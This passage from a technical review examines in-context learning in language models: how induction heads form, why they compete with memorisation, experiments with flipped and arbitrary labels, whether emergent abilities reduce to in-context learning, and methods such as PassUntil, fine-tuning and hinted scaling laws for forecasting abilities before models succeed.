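Chan and colleagues also found that a Zipfian distribution, in which a few classes are very common and most are rare, supported both kinds of learning at once. Word frequencies in natural language follow this pattern. Aoyama and colleagues found that a Zipfian distribution mattered for induction heads too, but only near the boundary. With 10% frequency and 30% reliability, induction heads formed only when the data had both a Zipfian distribution and groups of tokens that behaved alike.

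### Competition with memorisation

Variety matters across tasks as well as within them. Raventós and colleagues showed in 2023 that a transformer trained on too few regression problems learned to handle those problems, but could solve new ones from examples only if it had trained on enough different problems. In the same year, Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning can appear during training and later fade as the model comes to rely on information stored in its weights.

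Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) give a single account of both effects in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between a fixed set of states, here ten, and the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Before training, they drew $K$ chains at random. Every training sequence came from one of these chains, and the model had to predict each next state. $K$ therefore measures the diversity of the data.

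The model could work out the statistics from the sequence in front of it, which also works for new chains. Or it could use the sequence to identify which of the $K$ chains had produced it, and then apply the probabilities it had stored for that chain. Either way, it could use only how often each state occurred, or also which state followed which. This gives four strategies:

| | Counts single states | Counts neighbouring pairs |
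|---|---|---|
| Calculates from the sequence (generalises) | 1-Gen | 2-Gen |
| Identifies a stored chain (memorises) | 1-Mem | 2-Mem |

All the models began with 1-Gen, the crudest strategy. The induction head belongs to 2-Gen. It finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages over what followed them. What happened after the first stage depended on the number of chains:

| Chains in the training data | What the model learned after 1-Gen |
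|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | 1-Mem, then gradually 2-Mem |
| Between about 94 and 7,000 | 2-Gen abruptly, then 2-Mem later |
| More than about 7,000 | 2-Gen abruptly, apparently for good |

In the middle range, the model forms an induction head and generalises to new chains, but loses this ability with further training because memorising gives better predictions on the training data. A model that has memorised the chains can identify which one produced a sequence from a short stretch of it, whereas a model that counts pairs needs a longer stretch to get good estimates. Training on the original $K$ chains therefore continues to favour memorising, even though the model gets worse on new chains.

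Gibson and colleagues argue that the lower threshold depends on how quickly two circuits form, one that generalises and one that memorises. The generalising circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while the memorising circuit takes longer when there are more. Whichever circuit first makes better predictions gets more weight in the output, which slows the training of the other. To test this, they slowed down only the generalising circuit, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the model the identity of the chain it was seeing, the threshold rose about tenfold. Changing training speed alone moved the threshold, so it is not simply a limit on what the model can represent.

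Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. With 94 chains and 64 different seeds, some models formed an induction head early, while others had still not formed one after 50,000 training steps. This split resembles Zhao and colleagues' two clusters of runs, but here a mechanism explains it.

The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. Beyond some number of chains, the model cannot store and retrieve them well enough for memorisation to be worthwhile. The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from how long generalisation lasted at smaller values of $K$, and a second method gave about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves the stored probabilities cut the threshold by a factor of ten.

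If the same holds in language models, greater size could hinder generalisation. A larger model can store more tasks, so it needs more diverse data before memorisation stops being the better strategy. This is the opposite of the usual assumption that in-context learning emerges as models get larger, although developers normally increase the training data along with the model.

### Why the change is abrupt

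An induction head has two parts that are of little use separately. Gibson and colleagues describe them with two numbers: $\delta$, how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, and $\beta$, how strongly the second layer attends to positions with a matching predecessor. While both are small, the loss is roughly

$$L \approx L_0 - c_\beta\,\beta - c_\delta\,\delta - c\,\beta\delta$$

where $L_0$ is the loss of the crude 1-Gen strategy. The last term is the benefit of having both parts, and it is a product. If each part is at 0.1, the product is 0.01, and if each is at 0.5, it is 0.25. The other two terms come from weak statistical quirks of the data. For instance, a chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which makes it slightly useful to attend to the previous token.

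Those quirks slowly increase both numbers while the loss hardly changes. Once the numbers are large enough, attention quickly concentrates on the right positions and the loss drops steeply. In this model, an abrupt change in performance follows a long period of gradual change inside the network. A researcher could predict the drop by tracking $\beta$ and $\delta$, but probably not by watching only the loss.

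*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studied the previous-token part by itself, in a one-layer, one-head network that had to output the token before each position. The researchers varied the amount of training data instead of following a single training run, and calculated which attention pattern best fits the data and the model's built-in preferences together.

The answer depends on how attention turns match scores into weights. Almost all well-known language models use softmax, which exponentiates the scores and scales them to add up to one. With softmax, the two competing patterns are attending to every position equally and attending only to the previous token. As the amount of training data grows, the second pattern improves relative to the first. At about 300 training sequences, the best solution jumps from the first pattern to the second, and the loss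 drops discontinuously. Physicists call this a first-order transition, and freezing water is the standard example.

Linear attention leaves out the exponential and the scaling. With linear attention, the network first changed continuously from ignoring the context to attending to all of it equally. It then shifted gradually towards the previous token as the amount of data increased. Networks trained in the usual way closely matched the calculations for both types of attention. The same ability can therefore develop abruptly or gradually depending on the type of attention, even when the data and the metric are the same.

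Lavie and colleagues give a formula for the amount of data at which the softmax transition occurs, and it held up when they varied the sequence length and the number of different tokens. They also conclude that the transition gives no warning and is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities", which is true if one tries to predict it by extrapolating the loss from smaller datasets. The transition can be predicted with a good theory of the task, but researchers do not have such a theory for most abilities.

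Other in-context skills can develop more gradually, even in the same model. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of up to 200 facts such as "kc = f". The letters stand for elements of small mathematical groups, which have a rule for combining any two elements, like adding hours on a clock. The letters' meanings change between sequences, so the model must work out the rule from context each time.

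Todd and colleagues identified several ways to answer a question and tracked them during training:

- Copying: if "kc = f" appeared earlier, the answer to "kc =" is f. In many groups, so is the answer to "ck =".
- Identity: if "dc = c" appeared, then d acts like zero in addition, so the answer to "dp =" must be p.
- Cancellation: if "xb = g" appeared, then g cannot be the answer to "xy =" for any y other than b.
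- Associativity: the model chains several facts together to reach a new one.

The model learned copying first, as the loss dropped sharply. It then improved at identity and cancellation together, more gradually. It learned associativity last, and by the end of training it got only about 60% of those questions right, compared with over 90% for the others. Copying an earlier fact, directly or with the letters swapped, can answer about 80% of the training questions, so it is unsurprising that the model learned this before the subtler methods.

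Todd and colleagues also report an abrupt rise in accuracy on all the questions that a model cannot answer by copying. It is unclear how this fits with the gradual improvement they found in the separate skills.

### How far the small models can be trusted

These theories come from networks with one to four layers, and the results can change when the task does. The effect of context length is a good example. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, prove that in their simplified transformer, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length. Gibson and colleagues derive slower growth, and Aoyama and colleagues found the opposite trend in natural text:

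| Study | Data | Effect on training time of doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues | Minimal in-context task | 4 times as long |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains | About 1.8 times as long |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Web text | About 0.65 times as long, in updates |

Aoyama and colleagues suggest that this is because a longer context has opposing effects. It makes the right earlier token harder to find, but in natural text it also contains more repeated pairs and gives the model more tokens to learn from at each update. An artificial task can isolate the first effect, while in web text the other two seem to outweigh it. Relying on the theories alone would therefore give the wrong direction for the effect of context length in a real language model.

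The mechanism carries over much better. Researchers have found induction heads in models from two layers to 13 billion parameters, and the transplant experiment shows what they contribute on real text. They also seem to form reliably. When Fittschen and colleagues trained a network three times from the same random starting weights, with different data orders and vocabularies, induction heads formed each time but never in the same places. This evidence is probably the closest that research on in-context learning has come to the complexity-science standard, which requires an internal mechanism as well as a score.

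The numerical thresholds are much harder to apply to frontier models. A Markov-chain experiment has a definite number of tasks, but nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large body of text, so we can't say where a frontier model would fall relative to 94 or 7,000. Lavie and colleagues' network does only half of what an induction head does, and they list a two-layer model and natural-language data among the next steps. Larger models also have many more heads, and Olsson and colleagues warn that other mechanisms could account for more of the in-context learning in those models than induction heads do.

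Researchers also do not know whether large language models ever lose in-context learning as the small ones can. Olsson and colleagues' score stayed level to the end of training, and their models never saw the same text twice. But Gibson and colleagues' models could memorise without seeing a sequence twice, because the chains that generated the sequences kept recurring, much as facts and phrases recur across documents. The score could also stay level while a model changed from one mechanism to another. To find out, researchers would have to keep testing large models late in training on material that their weights cannot have stored.

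## Whether in-context learning is one ability and whether it explains the others

A model can use the solved examples in a prompt in two ways, which *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls "task recognition" and "task learning". If the examples are film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", the model may recognise sentiment classification, which appeared many times in pretraining, and apply what it already knows. If the labels are "foo" and "bar" instead, pretraining doesn't indicate which label goes with a favourable review, so the model has to learn the rule from the examples.

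In pure task recognition, it makes no difference which label belongs to which example:

$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Here $x$ is the new question, $y$ is the answer, and the $(x_i, y_i)$ are the solved examples. Mixing up the labels would not change the model's answers, so researchers can separate the two abilities by altering the labels.

The distinction also affects a well-known explanation of emergent abilities, that they are just in-context learning. If the examples only help a model recognise a task, the model must already have had the skill, and in-context learning doesn't explain where the skill came from.

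### Random, reversed and meaningless labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, put 16 solved examples in each prompt and replaced the answers with random ones. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using two prediction methods for each model. Random answers lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

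Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example questions with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups Min and colleagues compared. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the kind of text, the possible answers and the format. They concluded that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels.

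The average drops are small, but some individual drops are larger, such as nearly 14 points for one model on a financial sentiment test. Several of the smaller models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their scores much. On a task with two possible answers, about half of the random labels are correct anyway.

Reversing every label in the prompt's examples is a harsher test. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested this on six binary classification tasks, with 32 examples per prompt, and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the reversal therefore keeps its usual accuracy, while one that follows it becomes less accurate. Small models' accuracy barely changed, but that of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Following the reversal perfectly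 would have lowered it to 9.7%.

"Larger language models do in-context learning differently" describes following flipped labels in a prompt as an ability that emerges with scale, but the evidence for scale is weaker than that suggests. The accuracy of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters fell only to chance, and the paper classed it as a small model because it behaved like one, which is partly circular. The size of text-davinci-002 is not public, and it had also been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. PaLM is a better comparison because its three models differ only in size. Its accuracy fell as low as 31%, but three sizes are too few to show whether the change was sharp.

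Pan and colleagues compared correct labels, random labels and arbitrary symbols on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, scores stayed roughly flat as models grew, and even the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With arbitrary numbers as labels, small models gained little from extra examples, but large ones improved steadily. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with these numbers as with the normal labels.

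These results are mostly consistent. Min and colleagues worked largely with models of up to 13 billion parameters, which rely on recognition. The largest GPT-3 model could learn arbitrary labels but could not learn to reverse familiar ones, probably because a rule is easier to learn when it does not contradict what the model already knows. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) provides further evidence that labels matter. Reversing them usually made the predictions of LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse, as long as the models beat guessing to begin with.

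There are also signs that models handle task recognition and task learning separately. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies attention heads that contribute to each ability. The recognition heads attend more to the labels in the examples, while the learning heads attend more to the new question. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was correlated with worse in-context learning.

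In-context learning is therefore probably more than one ability, but the abilities are hard to separate. A model that sorts reviews into "foo" and "bar" may still recognise sentiment and learn only which label stands for which sentiment. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning could be an advanced form of recognition. Lu, Chen and colleagues found that large enough models could classify inputs by a linear rule with meaningless labels, which is better evidence of learning because the model has less to recognise.

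### When the rule in the prompt is false

Following reversed labels counts as success in these experiments, but a model that follows every rule in its prompt will also repeat its user's mistakes. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) introduced FakeContext-Bench to test whether models apply a rule from the prompt when they should not. It has 3,500 questions based on 700 false theories in seven subjects, including physics, history and statistics. Each prompt contains one of these theories, examples that fit it, and a question about the real world.

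In one prompt, a user claims to have discovered that a moving object's force is its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time taken. After three worked examples, the user asks for the actual average net force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The user's formula gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons. The correct answer is 4 × 6 / 3 = 8 newtons, because the force depends on the change in velocity.

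The main score is the share of true answers among all responses that match either the true answer or the false theory's answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55%. The other five frontier models ranged from 45% for Kimi K3 to 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

These scores do not show that the models believed the theories. In the force example, the user defines the new quantity as the object's "actual average net force" and then uses that phrase in the question. A model that answers 24 may be applying the theory because the user seems to be asking for that. When Li and colleagues removed the examples from prompts for Qwen3 base models (models with no training after pretraining), the share of true answers rose by about 30 percentage points, so the models often had the relevant knowledge. The benchmark measures whether a model uses that knowledge when the prompt points to a different answer, but some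 of the prompts leave the right response unclear.

Li and colleagues also report that larger Qwen3 models are better at ordinary in-context learning but worse at resisting misleading examples. The improvement is clear, with accuracy on a standard in-context learning benchmark rising from 45% at 0.6 billion parameters to 72% at 14 billion. The evidence for worse resistance is a small change in the share of true answers, which was between 27.5% and 27.7% at 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and 24.1% at 14 billion. Resistance did not improve with size, but there is little sign of a steady decline.

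Training had a much larger effect. After training on arbitrary labels, the 8-billion-parameter model's share of true answers fell from 28% to 10%. When Li and colleagues mixed in examples whose rule did not apply to the question, the share rose to 34%, and the model also improved at ordinary in-context learning. Learning a rule and judging whether it applies are therefore separate skills, and a model can get better at both.

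### The case that emergent abilities are in-context learning

In 2024 Sheng Lu, Irina Bigoulaeva and colleagues published "Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?" Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers found emergent abilities by giving models solved examples or by testing instruction-tuned models. To see what scale alone produces, one has to remove both kinds of help.
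2. Without that help, models show almost no such abilities. According to Berti and colleagues, the experiments covered 22 tasks and four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon), and scores were only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks.
3. The two exceptions do not require reasoning. One, Hindu Knowledge, tests memory, and the other, Nonsense Word Grammar, tests knowledge of language.
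4. Large base models can solve such tasks when the prompt contains examples, so in-context learning explains their success.
5. Instruction tuning lets a model use the same ability when the prompt contains only an instruction.

They conclude that these tasks provide no evidence that scale by itself produces reasoning.

The second premise is an experimental result, but it does not hold for every reported ability. The largest GPT-3 model, which had no instruction tuning, got a third of three-digit additions right without any examples in the prompt.

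Failing without examples is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, since a base model may not treat a bare question as something to answer. This is a problem of elicitation, the use of prompts, tools, hints or fine-tuning to bring out an ability that a model may already have. Min and colleagues found that examples with random labels worked almost as well as correctly labeled ones. Randomly labeled examples could hardly have taught the task, so the models must have had much of the skill before they saw the prompt.

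### Does instruction tuning replace the examples?

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested the fifth premise. They instruction-tuned 90 models from Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), and compared each tuned model, given only an instruction, with its base model, given solved examples. The two sets of scores had a significant rank correlation across tasks. On the BIG-Bench tasks, which were unlike anything in the tuning data, the tuned models solved nothing that the base models could not solve from examples.

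A correlation is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because some tasks are harder than others. Two students who learned mathematics in different ways would probably find the same exam questions difficult. The finding that tuning did not enable models to solve any new BIG-Bench tasks is more informative, but it covers only six tasks and fairly small models.

They also tried a more direct approach. They trained a model to write its own examples before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. The examples helped the base model, even on new tasks, which suggests that tuning had taught the first model to infer the kind of task from an instruction. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues note that the tuned model's own answer may not have depended on the examples it wrote.

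Besides replacing examples, instruction tuning changes how models respond to them. Lu, Chen and colleagues found that instruction-tuned PaLM models were better than the originals at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but worse at following reversed labels. Even when every label in the examples was reversed, their accuracy, measured against the original labels, never fell below chance. Text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned but followed reversed labels well, so the effect seems to depend on the tuning method or the model.

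A stronger test would be to find the components that a base model uses to learn from examples, disable them in the tuned version, and check whether the tuned version can still follow instructions. If it can, the two abilities do not share a mechanism.

### What happens when a model loses in-context learning

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) reports a case where in-context learning broke down. The study continued pretraining models, originally trained mainly on English, on either Basque alone or a mixture of Basque and 20% English. Both versions became about equally good at predicting Basque text. But on multiple-choice exams in Basque, the version trained with English improved by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only version never had a comparable rise.

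To find out why, they built a test called Copain, which contains no ordinary language. The model has to infer a rule from a few solved lists:

```
85, 24, 63: 85
29, 47, 79: 79
19, 81, 88:
```

The rule here is to pick the largest number, so the answer is 88. Without English, the smaller Llama 2 model's score on Copain fell almost to zero in the first few steps of training and recovered only partly. With English, the score declined slightly over the first 2,000 steps and then held steady.

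| Model and further training | Perplexity on Basque text (lower is better) | Basque exams | Copain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, before further training | 23.64 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| Basque with English | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| English only in the first 10% of training | 3.08 | 35.1% | 42.9% |
| Basque only, with averaged weights | 2.98 | 34.9% | 42.7% |
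| Basque only, with LoRA | 3.68 | 28.0% | 39.6% |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% | 29.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque with English | 2.82 | 42.5% | 47.8% |

The 13-billion-parameter models are the clearest evidence that loss does not always predict ability. The version trained without English predicted Basque slightly better than the version trained with English, but scored 7 points lower on the exams. This limits the finding by Du and colleagues that models with the same pretraining loss have similar abilities. Their models were trained on the same mixture of text, while these were trained on different mixtures.

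Elhady and colleagues also have some causal evidence. The weights of the version trained without English changed far more in the first ten steps than those of the version trained with English did in the whole run. Including English only in the first 1,000 steps limited this early disruption, as did repeatedly averaging the current weights with earlier ones. Both remedies preserved the 7-billion-parameter model's in-context learning and restored its exam scores. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, preserved most of the model's Copain score but barely improved its exam results. In-context learning was not enough by itself, since the model also had to learn Basque.

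Copain also measures the basic ability to answer with an item from a given list. Five of its seven tasks have three possible answers and two have four, so a model that picked at random from each list would score about 31%. A score of 20% means the model often failed even to pick an item from the list. The model probably lost the simple ability to copy the format of the examples, as well as the ability to infer a rule.

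The exam questions also came with solved examples, so a model that could no longer use examples would do badly even if it had learned the relevant facts. Leaving out English also did little harm to Llama 3.1, which already predicted Basque fairly well. It scored 54.8% on the exams without English and 55.8% with it.

### Does this remove emergence or relocate it?

Under Wei and colleagues' definition, an ability can be emergent even if the model needs examples in the prompt to show it. When a small and a large model get the same examples and only the large one succeeds, the examples alone cannot explain the difference. Either the large model is better at learning from them, or it has a skill that the small model lacks and the examples bring out.

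Pan and colleagues' results with arbitrary labels support the first possibility for classification, that models learn the task from the examples in the prompt. They call this task learning an emergent ability of large models. GPT-3's ability to add without examples fits the second possibility, that the skill formed in pretraining. In both cases, the argument by Sheng Lu and colleagues changes what counts as emergent, to task learning in the first and to skills formed in pretraining in the second.

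Tracing many separate jumps to one general ability would still be useful, because researchers could then measure how well small models learn from examples and use that to predict when other abilities will appear. The label experiments do not show that such prediction works, because they measured in-context learning and performance in the same models.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also conclude that fears of an existential threat from such models are overstated, but this does not follow from the mechanism. If a model can do something dangerous when suitably prompted, it matters little whether the ability depends on in-context learning, because a user can supply the prompt.

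### Models trained to reason

Most of this evidence comes from models built before 2024. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model writes out long attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Berti and colleagues doubt that the 22-task result still applies, citing scores such as 87.7% for OpenAI's o3 on PhD-level science questions.

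The argument concerned what base models can do without help, so high scores alone do not refute it, but they do make its conclusion less important. Even if a base model shows no reasoning without examples, further training may produce reasoning that the 2024 experiments could not have detected. This training directly rewards correct solutions, so the resulting abilities are harder to call emergent in the sense that nobody trained for them.

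Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) defend a broader version of the argument in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. They think models extrapolate from patterns in their training data, and that the prompt selects which patterns to use. This allows for some novelty, so models could, for instance, interpret the invented phrase "winking at pringles" after seeing one definition. But Bonial et al. also argue that models cannot apply knowledge to unfamiliar problems. They cite, among other evidence, a 2023 study in which the best models scored 0.4 on a test of recognising social blunders, compared with 0.82 for children aged 9 to 11. Those were Flan-T5 models, and their failures are very weak evidence about models trained to reason.

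Bonial and colleagues exclude agents and systems that use tools, because extra memory, feedback and computation can change a model's abilities. A long written chain of reasoning arguably does the same. Each step becomes part of the context for the next, so the model can work from intermediate results that were in neither the prompt nor its training data. In-context learning may be essential to this process, but the model may still be able to solve tasks that its base version could not solve from a few examples.

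The best way to find out would be to repeat the 22-task experiment on one recent model family after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after reinforcement learning. If the final model solved tasks that the base model could not solve with any number of examples or attempts, in-context learning inherited from pretraining would not fully explain its abilities.

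## Measuring progress before a model succeeds

Language models may get better at a task before any of them solves it. To forecast when a larger model will succeed, researchers need a measurement that changes while the benchmark score is still zero. They have tried allowing many more attempts, giving credit for partial progress, fine-tuning the model and giving it hints.

### What a score of zero rules out

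Suppose a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest success rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
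|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

A test of 100 questions may not distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds 3% of the time. The difference matters when users can easily check answers and keep trying. A user who gives the 3% model 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

The limit still holds when the questions differ in difficulty, because a model with the same average success rate is then even less likely to fail them all. Shared causes of failure are a bigger problem. If the prompt format prevents the model from answering correctly, or the grading program rejects correct answers, every attempt fails for the same reason, so a thousand failures provide no more information than one.

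### Sampling until the model succeeds

The obvious way to detect rarer successes is to let the model try each question many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, introduced a method called PassUntil. The model answers a question repeatedly, and a program grades each answer and stops after $r$ correct ones. If that took $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is

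$$\text{PU} = \frac{r}{K}$$

They set $r$ to 1 or 2 and gave up after, for example, 100,000 attempts. Easy questions take few attempts, so most of the computing goes to the hard ones.

To turn these rates into a forecast, they assumed that the loss on each token of the answer falls towards zero as the same power of model size $N$. The success rate is then $\exp(-cN^{-\alpha})$, the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for exact match. Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line:

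$$\ln(-\ln \text{PU}) = \ln c - \alpha \ln N$$

A researcher can fit this line to small models and extend it to a larger one.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and tested them on writing short programs, working out dates and guessing a film from a row of emojis. The emoji task is a standard example of an emergent ability. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and this rate rose steadily with model size. Before training the largest model, the team forecast its programming score to within 0.05%.

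A success rate that low is weak evidence that a model has the ability. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would hit a one-token answer about once in 50,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as *It*, to limit lucky guesses. But a small model could still raise its success rate by learning to reply with a film title, without getting better at reading emojis. The reason for the improvement doesn't matter for forecasting as long as the trend continues.

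With $r = 1$, the estimate is also biased upwards. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the average value of $1/K$ is about 7 in 1,000, because a few lucky early passes produce very high estimates. Waiting for a second pass reduces the overestimate to about a factor of two, and using $(r-1)/(K-1)$ instead removes it. The relative error with $r = 1$ is largest where successes are rarest, so the smallest models look better than they are.

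On some tasks, success rates departed from the straight line, rising smoothly but faster than the formula predicts. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence, and GPT-3's addition scores show the same pattern. A line fitted before the acceleration would give too low a forecast, so better resolution can show that small models are improving but may not show how fast larger ones will improve.

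PassUntil also takes a lot of computation. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, a model must generate about ten million answers for a 100-question test. The method does not suit multiple-choice tests, because a model can often guess the right answer.

### Fine-tuning a model to bring the rise forward

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to forecast when models that scored no better than chance on a task would start to improve. Fine-tuning on examples of the task raised scores above chance in models that were too weak to beat chance with few-shot prompting. With more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models scored above chance.

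Like Du and colleagues, they ordered models by pretraining loss, and they described the score with a flat line that bends upwards:

$$\text{score} = A \max(E - \ell,\, 0) + B$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's pretraining loss, $B$ is roughly the score from guessing, $E$ is the loss at which the score starts to improve, and $A$ is how steeply it rises. For example, if $B$ is 25%, $E$ is 2.2 and $A$ is 100 points per unit of loss, a model with a loss of 2.3 scores 25% and one with a loss of 2.0 scores 45%.

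Snell and colleagues then let the bend depend on $D$, the number of fine-tuning examples:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

They fitted $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ to many fine-tuned models. To forecast the bend without fine-tuning, they set $D$ to the number of examples in a few-shot prompt.

The researchers used saved copies of OpenLLaMA models from different points in training, so they did not have to train a new family. On all four benchmarks tested, including MMLU and GSM8K, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the loss at which scores actually began to rise. In some cases, the forecast worked using only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point.

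An error of 0.1 in loss is substantial, because under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a model with a loss near 2 has to double in size to lower it by that much. A fourfold lead in compute is also small compared with the thirteenfold difference in size between GPT-3's two largest models.

Fine-tuning may teach a model an ability it lacked, so a fine-tuned model's success does not show that it already had the ability. Snell and colleagues avoid this problem by using fine-tuned scores only to forecast when models will improve with prompting alone. Their method requires access to the model's weights and enough examples to train on. The smallest useful training sets often contained a few hundred examples.

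### Giving the model part of the solution

A newer method, which van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues describe in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), leaves the model unchanged and makes the questions easier. A hint level $H$ sets the amount of help, and $H = 0$ is the original benchmark. They tried three kinds of hint:

- **Truncation:** the prompt includes the beginning of a worked solution. At $H = 0.3$, the model sees the first 30%. The solutions are reworded so that they never state the final answer.
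- **Masking:** the prompt includes the whole solution with some words blanked out at random. At $H = 0.3$, the model sees 30% of the words.
- **Logit mixing:** a stronger "teacher" model influences every token that the tested model writes.

A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In logit mixing, the score for token $j$ is

$$s_j = z_j^{\text{model}} + H\, z_j^{\text{teacher}}$$

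where $z_j^{\text{model}}$ and $z_j^{\text{teacher}}$ are the two models' logits. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the tested model gives the right one a probability of 10% while the teacher gives it 90%. With ordinary sampling, the mixture gives it 25% at $H = 0.5$, 50% at $H = 1$ and 90% at $H = 2$.

The main test used Delphi, a family of models trained with the same recipe at twelve levels of compute from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOPs. Without hints, every model below $10^{22}$ FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K's maths word problems. With half the words of the solution shown as a hint, every model from $9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs upwards scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with both the hint level and compute, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones.

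They described accuracy with a formula that they call the floored sigmoid law:

$$\text{accuracy}(C,H) = \max\big(F,\; L + (A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

- $C$ is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, or of the parameter count for families that they compared by size.
- $H$ is the hint level.
- $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.
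- $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much scale and hints help, and $\beta_3$ shifts the curve left or right.
- $A$ is the highest accuracy the S-curve can reach, and $L$ is the lowest. $L$ is not a loss here.
- $F$ is the floor. Accuracy stays at $F$ until the S-curve rises above it.

Because of the floor, the formula can produce a flat stretch followed by a rise, although the S-curve underneath rises all along.

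The formula treats help and scale as interchangeable. Suppose $\beta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_2 = 8$. Raising $H$ by 0.5 then has the same effect as raising $C$ by 2, or using 100 times as much compute. A model trained with $10^{20}$ FLOPs would score the same at $H = 0.5$ as a $10^{22}$-FLOP model with no hints. Researchers can therefore estimate the rest of the curve by giving hints to small models that fail the original benchmark.

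To make a forecast, van Adrichem and colleagues fit the formula to small models at every hint level, then set $H = 0$ and enter the large model's compute. They used logit mixing and Delphi models trained with at most $10^{20}$ FLOPs to forecast the $10^{23}$-FLOP model's GSM8K score. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%. A standard law, fitted to the same small models' scores without hints, gave a forecast 13 points too low. Adding models trained with up to $10^{22}$ FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points.

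Masking and truncation need no teacher, so the researchers could also use them on the Qwen and Gemma families, with competition maths from AIME and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. In 17 of 19 comparisons, the average of the two methods' forecasts was closer to the largest model's score than the standard law's forecast was. Across all the model families and benchmarks, hinted laws had a median error of 4.3 points, against 21 for the standard law.

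The standard law is a weak baseline because scores near zero barely constrain its fit. When fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it forecast almost 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points, but guessing zero would have been off by only 12. The small size of the 3-point errors is better evidence for hinting than the comparison with the standard law's 21-point error.

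### What hinted forecasts require

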